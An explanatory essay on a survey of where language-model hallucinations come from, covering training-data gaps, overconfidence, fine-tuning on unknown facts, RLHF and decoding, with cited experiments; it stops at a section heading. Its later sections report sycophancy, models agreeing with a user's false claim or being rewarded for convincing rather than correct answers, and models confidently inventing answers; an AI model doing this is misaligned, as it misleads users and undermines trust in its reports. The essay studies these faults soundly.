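# Where language model hallucinations come from, according to the survey by Yue Zhang and colleagues

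## The survey and its four sources of hallucination

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Researchers call it hallucination when a model produces plausible text that departs from the facts, from the document it was given, or from its own earlier sentences. Before ChatGPT, researchers in machine translation and summarisation usually used the word for output that made no sense or had no support in the source document. Chatbots now take questions on any subject, often without a source document, and the word now also covers factual errors. These errors are hard to spot because the writing around them is good. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean* that even experts in medicine and law have trouble recognising some of them.

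Their survey reviews other researchers' papers on how to detect, explain and reduce hallucination. It has fifteen authors. The first is Yue Zhang of Soochow University in China (several researchers in the field share the name), who worked on it as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent. Three co-authors were also interns there, and eight were on its staff, including the corresponding author, Leyang Cui.

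Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) posted a preprint under the same title on 3 September 2023 and revised it three weeks later. They submitted the survey to *Computational Linguistics* in September 2024. The journal accepted it in June 2025 and published the final version in its December 2025 issue. The list of causes hardly changed between versions. Cui (2024), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, a short summary of the preprint for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the same four sources in the same order as the journal version. At least one piece of evidence in the chapter on sources is new, a 2024 comparison of ways to choose the next word. The material on models that flatter their users probably predates the journal submission, since the papers behind it are already listed under "source" in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-hallucination-survey*, an April 2024 copy of the survey's companion reading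 list.

### Three types of hallucination

Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a short text about playing basketball with "my friend Hill", and the model's summary begins "Lucas and I love playing basketball". They also gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which counts as an input-conflicting hallucination even if it is true, because the paragraphs did not include that detail.

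A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, writes three sentences about Adam Silver, who held the post, and then refers to "Stern's words and actions", although David Stern was Silver's predecessor. The survey suggests this may happen because models have trouble keeping track of a long text or picking out the relevant part of it.

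A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts facts about the world outside the conversation. For example, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was, and the model answers "Queen Urraca of Castile". The correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona.

The formal definition of this last type is wider than the example. It covers output that contradicts established knowledge and output that cannot be verified against it. Zhang and colleagues admit that the second half is disputed. Many people would not call an idea for a research paper a hallucination merely because nobody can look it up, and the survey accepts that such output may do no harm. It counts all unverifiable content anyway, to keep the standard clear. The group has not always done so. Cui defines the type as content unfaithful to established world knowledge and leaves out the clause on verification. Including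 unverifiable content matters for any account of causes, because a false claim picked up from the web could explain the wrong queen but has little to do with an untested research idea.

The survey also distinguishes hallucination from several other faults. If a model gives the capital of France as "the capital of a European country", its answer is ambiguous. If it replies "Sorry, I don't know" to a question it should be able to answer, its reply is under-informative. By this definition, a model that refused every question would never hallucinate, so a low hallucination rate is good only if the model also answers a decent share of questions correctly.

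Most recent research, and most of the survey, concerns the fact-conflicting type. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons: researchers had already studied the other types at length in translation and summarisation, and factual errors do more damage in practice. Factual errors are also harder to check, because no single authoritative reference covers every question a user might ask. The chapter on sources is therefore mainly about answers like "Queen Urraca of Castile", and does little to explain errors like the change from Silver to Stern.

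### How a model comes to answer a question

The survey covers four stages of a model's training and use: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and inference. A problem at any of these stages can lead the model to answer the question about Afonso's mother incorrectly.

In pretraining, developers collect text, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion of them. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make the token that really came next more probable. If a web page contains the words "Afonso II was the son of Sancho I and Dulce", training on that page raises the probability of "Dulce" after the rest of the sentence. The model stores the fact only in its weights,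 and researchers call this parametric knowledge. A page that named the wrong woman would shift the weights in the same way, because the procedure checks predictions against the text, not against historical fact. Urraca of Castile was Afonso's wife, so her name often appears near his, and a model that has stored the family tree poorly may well give her name a high probability where "Dulce" belongs.

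A pretrained model continues text, so it might follow the question about Afonso with more quiz questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer instead. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, again by making each token of the example more probable. These collections are much smaller than the pretraining text. Alpaca, a popular one, has 52,000 examples, and LIMA has 1,000. One example might pair the question about Afonso with a sentence naming Dulce. From many such pairs, the model learns to answer questions directly and confidently, even when a particular fact is missing from its weights.

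In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect people's judgements of which answers they prefer and fit a second network, the reward model, to those judgements. The reward model gives any answer a score, which is used in place of human approval. The language model then writes answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. For the question about Afonso, the model might at various times write "Dulce of Barcelona", "Queen Urraca of Castile" and "I don't know". If the people judging checked the genealogy, "Dulce of Barcelona" would score best, but if they went by tone, a confident "Urraca" could outscore "I don't know".

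Inference is the stage at which a user asks the question and the model, its weights now fixed, writes the reply. It does so one token at a time. Each new token depends on the question and on every token already written, so the probability of a whole answer y to a question x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

At each step the software needs a rule for choosing a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random from the probable ones. Suppose each name is a single token and, after "The mother of Afonso II was", a model gives "Dulce" a probability of 0.6 and "Urraca" 0.3. Greedy decoding then always produces "Dulce", which is correct. Sampling in proportion to these probabilities produces "Urraca" about three times in ten, and the model then generates the rest of the text based on that name. If the two probabilities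 were reversed, greedy decoding would produce the wrong name every time.

### The four sources

Zhang and colleagues identify four primary sources of hallucination, in this order:

1. The model lacks the relevant knowledge or has taken in false knowledge from its training text. This includes cases where it treats names that often occur together as though a fact connected them.
2. The model overestimates its abilities. It has only an imprecise grasp of its knowledge boundary, the line between what it knows and what it does not, and so it makes up an answer with unwarranted certainty.
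3. The alignment process, meaning SFT and RLHF, pushes the model the wrong way. Fine-tuning on answers that the model lacks the knowledge to support encourages it to invent, and human feedback can lead to sycophancy, in which the model gives the answer the user seems to favour instead of the correct one.
4. The way the model generates text adds errors. Random sampling can pick a wrong token, and after an early mistake a model may make further false claims to stay consistent with it, which researchers call hallucination snowballing.

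Zhang and colleagues describe these sources as spanning the stages of a model's life, but the four sources do not correspond one-to-one with the four stages. Missing and false knowledge belongs to pretraining, the alignment problem covers both SFT and RLHF, and the generation problem belongs to inference. Overestimated ability shows at inference, when the model answers a question it should have declined, but the survey does not tie its origin to any one stage. Pretraining may leave a model with a poor estimate of what it knows. Or the estimate may be fair, and fine-tuning on assured answers may teach the model to ignore it, in which case overconfidence is partly a result of the alignment problem and not a separate source. Other researchers divide the causes into data, training and inference, so they have to assign overconfidence to one of those stages.

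The sources can also act together on a single answer. A model may have stored Dulce's name weakly and Urraca's strongly, may have no reliable signal of its own uncertainty, may have learned in fine-tuning to answer every question, and may then draw the wrong name at random. Each would explain part of the error, and each needs a different test. One could search the training text for Dulce's name, or ask the model the question before and after fine-tuning. Asking for its confidence would show whether it has any signal of uncertainty. Running it many times with greedy decoding and with sampling would show how much of the error is due to chance. The survey cites papers that study these factors individually, but it does not divide a set of errors among the four.

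### What kind of evidence a survey provides

Zhang and colleagues chose the papers by their own judgement, looking for new insights, robust experimental results or reliable ways of evaluating models, and favouring recent publications. In a systematic review, common in medicine, researchers set their search terms and inclusion rules in advance and count the papers they exclude. Zhang and colleagues do not describe doing any of this. Readers can use the survey to learn which explanations researchers had put forward and where to find the arguments for them. But the number of supporting studies in the survey is a poor guide to an explanation's strength, because nobody knows what a wider search would have found.

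Zhang and colleagues ran no experiment to compare the sources. They report three small observations of their own: the exchange about Steve Jobs, a conversation in which ChatGPT gave Denver's population correctly in English and wrongly in Chinese, and a preliminary manual inspection of the Alpaca dataset, where they found a considerable number of hallucinated answers. The inspection bears on causes because it shows that fine-tuning data can itself contain falsehoods, but they give no figure. They also collect benchmark scores for well-known models of 2023 and 2024. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.8 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9. The two models differ in training text, fine-tuning and much else, so the gap of about ten points cannot be attributed to any one source.

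The evidence on causes is also older than the publication date suggests. Every work cited in the chapter on sources dates from 2023 or earlier, except the 2024 comparison of decoding methods. The survey cites a 2024 experiment on fine-tuning with new facts only in the later chapter on remedies, although the experiment is directly relevant to the alignment explanation.

Zhang and colleagues do not rank the four sources in this chapter, but two remarks elsewhere in the survey suggest conflicting rankings. In a passage on model editing, a set of techniques for altering individual facts inside a trained model, they write that hallucinations "may primarily stem from" memorised falsehoods or missing facts. That would make knowledge the main source. In a passage on models' internal states, they discuss work in which a classifier could often tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement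 was true, which suggests that the model already held the information. They then quote, with apparent approval, a suggestion by Agrawal, Mackey and Kalai that hallucination may owe more to generation techniques than to what the model represents internally. That would put generation ahead of knowledge, at least for facts the model has stored. Zhang and colleagues do not reconcile the two remarks, but both could be true for different questions. A model could fail to name Afonso's mother because its weights never stored the name, or because it stored the name but failed to produce it.

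## Missing, false and outdated knowledge from pretraining

The first and simplest source of hallucination in the survey is that the model never learned a fact, learned it wrong, or learned a version that is now out of date. A model's knowledge goes out of date because its weights stop changing when training ends, so a model asked who runs a company will name whoever ran it when developers collected the text. On this view the fault lies in the training text, and the model's reasoning and writing may be sound. If so, models should do worst on facts that few pages mention, and training on fuller, cleaner text should fix the problem.

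Zhang and colleagues cite eleven papers for this explanation. Some of them test it directly, while others concern something rather different.

### Famous and obscure subjects

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do worse on little-known facts. They asked sixteen models 18,171 short questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects from Wikipedia. They ranked the subjects by popularity, using measures such as the number of IMDb votes for a film, and split them into three groups that each held a third of the total popularity. The least popular group therefore contains far more subjects than the most popular one, including 99.9% of the films. The team told the models to answer briefly and to reply "unsure" when not confident. ChatGPT graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample of 840.

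| Model | Subjects | Right | Wrong | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Popular | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4 | Middling | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 | Obscure | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Popular | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Middling | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Obscure | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Accuracy fell as subjects became more obscure, as expected from the explanation, and the other models showed the same pattern. Making a model bigger did not reliably help. The 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, scored slightly below the 33-billion version trained on the same text, which suggests that accuracy was limited by the training text rather than the model's capacity.

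GPT-4 gave fewer false answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones, because it declined almost two thirds of the questions about obscure ones. Llama 2 declined about as often regardless of popularity, so it gave more false answers about obscure subjects. When GPT-4 did answer, it was wrong 46% of the time on obscure subjects and 37% on popular ones, which still reflects the gap in its knowledge. Missing knowledge therefore explains why a model cannot give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of saying "unsure". Sun and colleagues suggest that the model's internal assessment of its own confidence also plays a part.

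The team also used popularity as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training text, which they did not count. Even for the most popular tenth of the popular group, GPT-4 answered only 46% of questions correctly. Scarce training text may partly explain this too, since few pages may mention some details of a famous film.

### Knowledge that gets in the way

A model can also go wrong because of something it has learned correctly. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied a task in which a model reads one statement, the premise, and decides whether a second statement, the hypothesis, follows from it. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers then swapped the verb phrase in each premise for a random one, giving pairs such as "George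 Bush resided in Texas" with the same hypothesis. The hypothesis no longer follows, so a model that says it does has made an error. (In a manual check, about 10% of the altered pairs turned out to be valid implications by accident.)

They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and used its reply as a sign of whether the training text had contained the statement. GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41% of the random pairs when it had called the hypothesis true and 19% when it had not, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for Google's PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely narrowed its gap. Names seemed to trigger the memories. When the researchers replaced the names in valid pairs with other well-known names of the same kind, the share of implications GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92% to 55%.

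The survey describes this as a strong correlation between hallucination and the distribution of the training data, but McKenna and colleagues measured what the models treated as true and did not search any training data. They estimated word frequencies from Google's collection of scanned books to study a second bias, towards accepting a hypothesis whose wording is more common than the premise's. They still have good reason to attribute the errors to pretraining, because LLaMA and PaLM made the same errors as GPT-3.5, and only GPT-3.5 had been fine-tuned.

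In the Bush example, the model has a true and relevant fact but uses it in place of the premise. This error is closer to an input-conflicting hallucination than to naming the wrong queen. Two other papers on the survey's list also concern how models use knowledge more than whether they have it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Li and co-authors found in 2022 that models sometimes treat words that appear close together, or often appear together, as factually connected. This would fit "Urraca", a name that often appears with Afonso's. Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023) add failures of recall and reasoning. A model might have stored that Sancho I was Afonso's father and that Dulce was Sancho's queen, but still fail to combine the two facts.

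### False and outdated text

The survey relies on Dziri, Milton and colleagues' *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022) for the claim that models repeat and even amplify falsehoods in human writing. They examined three collections of conversations in which paid online workers chatted about a topic with a short passage about it in front of them. Two linguists judged samples of the replies and found that 62% to 67%, depending on the collection, contained something the passage did not support. The team then fine-tuned three models on each collection. The model's rate of unsupported replies exceeded the human rate in eight of the nine pairings of model and collection. On one collection, for example, the rate was 81% for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 62% for humans. In the ninth pairing, a model built to stick to the passage had a rate of 36%, but it often achieved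 this by copying large chunks of the passage.

These results are limited evidence about pretraining because the conversations are fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues extend the finding to web text without saying so. Dziri and colleagues also counted a reply as hallucinated if the passage did not support it, even if the reply was true. More than half of the hallucinated replies in each collection expressed opinions, feelings or personal experience, and a worker who writes "I love this film" does not add a falsehood to the data. The study shows that models learn to depart from the source they are given, and that they amplify this tendency. Dziri and colleagues suggest that bias learned from internet text also affects the models' behaviour, but they leave that for later work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers better support for the survey's claim,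 listing three other studies in which models reproduced errors from their training text.

The survey mentions outdated knowledge only in a parenthesis, which cites 2022 papers by Liska and colleagues and by Luu and colleagues without reporting their results. *Head-to-Tail* does not measure the problem either, because it excludes questions whose answers change over time and, for most of its sources, subjects too recent to have a settled popularity. There is little doubt about the mechanism, since fixed weights do not update when facts change. But none of the evidence the survey describes shows what share of hallucinations comes from outdated facts.

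### Whether a model can tell what it knows

GPT-4's many "unsure" replies relate to the survey's second source of hallucination, models' overestimation of their own ability. Gaps in a model's knowledge would do little harm if the model could recognise them. Researchers test this partly by measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers a 70% probability of being correct, about seventy of them are correct.

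The most encouraging results come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. The team also had models answer open questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Answers that a model rated more likely true than false were right far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The team then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. On trivia the predictor scored 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every question the model can answer above every one it cannot. The models therefore had a usable signal of their own uncertainty, but a predictor trained only on trivia did much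 worse on some other tasks, scoring 0.61 on filling in a missing word in a story.

The survey qualifies this by saying that right and wrong answers from very large models could have similar entropy, which would mean that the models are equally confident in both. Entropy here measures how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question many times. Kadavath and colleagues report a different result in an appendix, where they drew 200 answers to each question. On trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model had lower average entropy on the questions it got right than on those it got wrong, so its confidence did differ. On a programming test, entropy became a worse guide as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct. The researchers concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of what a model knows. This does not show that large models are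 as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Evidence of overconfidence comes instead from Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*. They asked five models whether they could answer a question, had them answer it, and then asked whether the answer was correct. On the first of three question sets, GPT-4 predicted that it could not answer 15% of the questions. It classified 90% of its answers as correct, but only 35% exactly matched the reference answer. Exact matching exaggerates the gap because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently, but this is unlikely to explain all 55 percentage points.

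Not every model was too willing to answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, ChatGPT could answer only 21% correctly and declined 78%, which is about the right rate. But it was poor at judging which questions it could answer. Of those it attempted, it got 31% right, and the figures imply that it declined about two thirds of the questions it could have answered correctly.

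The survey's comparison with humans comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* by Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023). They mixed 1,032 unanswerable questions with 2,337 answerable ones and measured how well models expressed uncertainty about the unanswerable ones. GPT-4 scored 75.5 and people scored 84.9 on a measure that combines how many unanswerable questions they caught with how few answerable ones they wrongly flagged. The human score is based on two volunteers who judged 100 questions, and GPT-4 was also tested on only 100.

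A larger difficulty is that the unanswerable questions don't test whether a model notices gaps in its own knowledge. One is whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deepest parts of the sea, and others concern philosophy, the future or unsettled science. Recognising that such a question has no definite answer is a different skill from noticing that one has never learned the name of Afonso's mother. The scoring even penalises the second skill. Yin and colleagues assumed that models knew the answers to the answerable questions, because Wikipedia contains them, but GPT-4 got only 43% of these right. If it had expressed uncertainty about the rest, the measure would have counted each such reply as an error. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests the second skill more directly, using 453 expert-level questions. In a separate turn of the conversation, the model has to say whether it was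 able to answer correctly.

Kadavath and colleagues and Ren and colleagues reach different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Kadavath's team at Anthropic mostly read probabilities from models that had only been pretrained, while Ren's team mostly relied on what chat models stated in words. Alignment training seems to cause some of the overconfidence. An OpenAI chart reprinted by Kalai and colleagues shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues found the same loss of calibration in their models trained with human feedback, although a single uniform adjustment that flattened the probabilities largely corrected it. All these measurements come from models of 2022 and 2023, and the exact figures may not hold for current models.

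### Why error-free text would not be enough

Zhang and colleagues call cleaning up the training text an intuitive remedy. It should reduce the falsehoods that a model copies from that text. But Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology prove that a model that has only been pretrained can be expected to produce false statements even if every sentence it trained on was true. Their proof extends an argument that Kalai and Vempala made for a simpler setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

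The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose a collection of text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct. Eighty million are about people who appear at least twice, and 20 million are about people who appear exactly once. The share of statements about people who appear once, here 20%, is called the singleton rate. The mathematician Alan Turing's estimate is that this rate roughly equals the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone who has not appeared at all. About one new birthday question in five will therefore be about a person missing from the text. The model has no information about that person's birthday and, if it names a date, will be right one time in 365. The errors occur on these unseen people. The model may have learned the birthdays it saw once perfectly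 well, and the proof uses them only to estimate how many it never saw.

The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training statements and δ measures miscalibration. With W = 364 the second term is about 0.005, and with N = 100 million the third is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the model answers at least 18% of birthday questions falsely. A companion result shows that a suitable training method could keep the rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact for this example. It is useless for small collections: with 10,000 statements the third term alone is 0.9.

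A model could avoid all these errors by always replying "I don't know", and the term δ accounts for this possibility. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its text, and text about birthdays mostly gives dates. A model that always declined would not match this text, which would make δ almost 1 and the bound uninformative. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is larger, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the text better.

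The result requires that the correct answers be random and unrelated to one another, that there be only one way to write each fact, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Birthdays nearly meet these conditions, but the name of Afonso's mother does not, since a model could infer it from a page about Sancho's marriage. The theorem leaves out false statements in the training text, which would probably raise the error rate.

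Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Deliberately making the model less calibrated, by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the theory has a practical use, since simple counts in the training text could predict how often a well-calibrated model will hallucinate.

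Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that adding training text alone cannot prevent hallucination. They replace calibration with a weaker condition, that the model gives some probability to statements absent from its training text. Any model that meets this condition will, with high probability, hallucinate. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true as far as the training text can show. This assumption again suits birthdays better than arithmetic or family trees, where the training text provides evidence about unseen statements.

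Kalai and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that have only been pretrained. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and later training could in principle teach a model to decline when it has no information. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, which had received such later training, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

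## How fine-tuning and human feedback can teach a model to make things up

The survey's third source of hallucination is later training of the kind DeepSeek-V3 received. Zhang and colleagues make one claim about imitating example answers and another about human feedback.

### Imitating answers the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out the argument about imitation in an April 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained network as a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning how to turn those facts into answers. One fine-tuning example might pair a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already stores this fact learns to give correct answers. Another example might pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model never came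 across the film in pretraining, it has no stored fact to use, so it learns to answer without one. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has stored. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more for the same reason, since ChatGPT stores more facts than they do.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg restated the argument that month in a note, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He writes that a model trained to imitate an answer it does not know may memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good. If it instead generalises, as its developers want, it learns to make things up. He limits the argument to questions that depend on stored knowledge, because a model that summarises a supplied text can take the facts from that text. Goldberg says the argument "provably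 holds", but he gives no formal proof or experiment.

In the comments below the note, some readers objected that fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so the model could learn that the film is called "Solo", as it would in pretraining. Another cited a figure from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT showing that fine-tuned models hallucinated less than the pretrained models and less than models that had also received RLHF. According to a further reply, only the largest model showed the advantage over RLHF. In their chapter on sources, Zhang and colleagues cite only the talk and the note for the disputed claim.

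### A test with unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The survey does not cover this experiment until its chapter on remedies.

They first had to find out what the model knew. They put each question to the pretrained model in ten different prompts, each of which began with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and answers. For each prompt they collected one answer by greedy decoding and sixteen by sampling, 170 answers in all. The greedy answer could change from prompt to prompt because the examples changed. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

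| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not used | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not used | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

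The researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of Unknown questions ranged from none to all. They tested the fine-tuned models on other questions of the same twelve kinds, such as where a place is. The models learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others, and accuracy on the test questions fell as they did so. A fitted line describes the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

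accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned to answer correctly, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same for Unknown examples. Suppose half the set is known and half Unknown, and the model has learned all the known half, so K = 0.5. The predicted accuracy is about 40.1% if the model has learned a tenth of the Unknown half (U = 0.05), and 36.4% if it has learned all of it (U = 0.5). Gekhman and colleagues measured somewhat higher accuracies for this mixture, but the drop was similar, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

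The first of those measured figures comes from early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, here after five to ten passes through the data. The second comes from fifty passes. Removing the Unknown examples made hardly any difference at the early stopping point, but they could do severe damage with longer training. A model trained only on Unknown examples answered 96% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 56% after fifty passes.

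Lower accuracy does not always mean more hallucination, because a model can also lose accuracy by declining to answer. But in the half-and-half case, the model answered every test question, so the drop in accuracy came entirely from wrong answers.

Early stopping may offer less protection than these results suggest. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four types of fact, and in some runs made every answer of one type new to the model. After only three passes, accuracy on that type fell by more than half. For birth years it fell from 55% to 25%, even though the model had already learned the birth years it was tested on.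 Accuracy on the other types fell by at most about three percentage points.

The damage was much smaller when the same type also included some familiar facts. Dang and colleagues found that as the model learned new facts, its attention weakened to the person's name, the part of the question that identifies the fact. Adding familiar facts at the end of training, as a fifth of the data, restored much of that attention and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts.

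### A habit of guessing or damaged memory

Schulman's argument implies that a fine-tuned model will invent answers to questions it cannot answer, but these experiments mainly show a model failing on questions it could answer before, so they do not quite test his argument. Gekhman and colleagues still interpret their result as a learned habit of giving ungrounded answers. They point out that the harm spread to seven kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming a company's founder. Forgetting could also explain this pattern, if learning new facts damages the storage of old ones.

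Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate the two explanations. They taught models made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds of name should encourage a general habit of guessing equally, because the model knew none of the answers beforehand. But a million facts about realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, compared with no more than 4 for random labels. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names became more like real ones. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the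 model's answer for Milan towards Greece.

This is good evidence that forgetting causes much of the damage, but it does not rule out that the model also learns to guess. A model might learn to guess about anything that looks like a city but treat random labels as a separate kind of question. Kaplan and colleagues also define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so they do not measure how often a model makes up answers to questions it could not answer before.

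Their remedy fits the forgetting explanation. They first train the model briefly on familiar facts, keep a frozen copy, and add a penalty during further training when the model's output probabilities move away from the copy's. In their main experiment, this reduced the drop in accuracy on familiar facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. The problem was milder with realistic data. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered accuracy on familiar facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while with the remedy it rose to 85.2%.

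Models can forget some facts even when they are fine-tuned without unknown ones. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained two models only on MaybeKnown questions. Afterwards, about 9% of the facts that Qwen2-7B had known best dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown, compared with about 1% for LLaMA3-8B. A little of this drop is due to chance, because the categories depend on random prompts.

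### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Because models imitate their training examples, developers can try to teach them to decline questions by adding examples in which the answer is "Sorry, I don't know". Zhang and colleagues object that models trained this way generalise poorly to questions unlike those in the training data. They also object that the refusals reflect what the annotator does not know, which may differ from what the model does not know. For example, an annotator who has never heard of Afonso II might write "I don't know" where the model has stored Dulce's name, and so teach it to withhold a correct answer.

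One way to answer the second objection is to test the model first. Gekhman and colleagues did this with their half-and-half training set and replaced the answers to all the Unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the real answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Training the first model for longer did not lower its accuracy on the questions it answered. Of these experiments, this one also supports Schulman's argument most clearly, because changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions changed how the model handled unfamiliar test questions.

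Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta also matched the fine-tuning data for its Llama 3 models to what the models knew. According to the survey, the Llama team included refusals in its fine-tuning data, as did Wan and co-authors, four of whom also worked on the survey. The first objection is harder to answer, because the refusal experiment used test questions of the same kinds as the training questions. It therefore does not show whether the model would decline appropriately on, say, a medical question.

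### Rewarding answers that people like

The survey's second claim is that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes primarily from RLHF, because RLHF optimises the model for human preferences even when these conflict with the truth. Sycophancy can cause factual errors even when the model has the right information. For example, a model might name Dulce as Afonso II's mother when the user expresses no opinion, but agree with a user who writes, "I think Afonso II's mother was Urraca of Castile, is that right?"

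The papers Zhang and colleagues cite support this less strongly than the survey's wording suggests. One, by Radhakrishnan and co-authors, is mainly about splitting a question into smaller ones so that a model's written reasoning is more faithful. Another, by Jerry Wei and co-authors, proposes a way to reduce sycophancy. It reports that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models increased with model size and with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF cannot be the only cause.

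A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which the survey does not cite, supports the claim more directly. It found that people, and reward models trained on people's judgements, sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic.

Human feedback can reward falsehoods even when the user has expressed no opinion. Schulman said in his talk that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". The people who compare answers may lack the information to check them. He also said OpenAI's reward model at the time learned only which of two answers was better, not by how much. It therefore gave the model little guidance on when to answer, when to hedge and when to decline.

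### How the scoring changes the best answer

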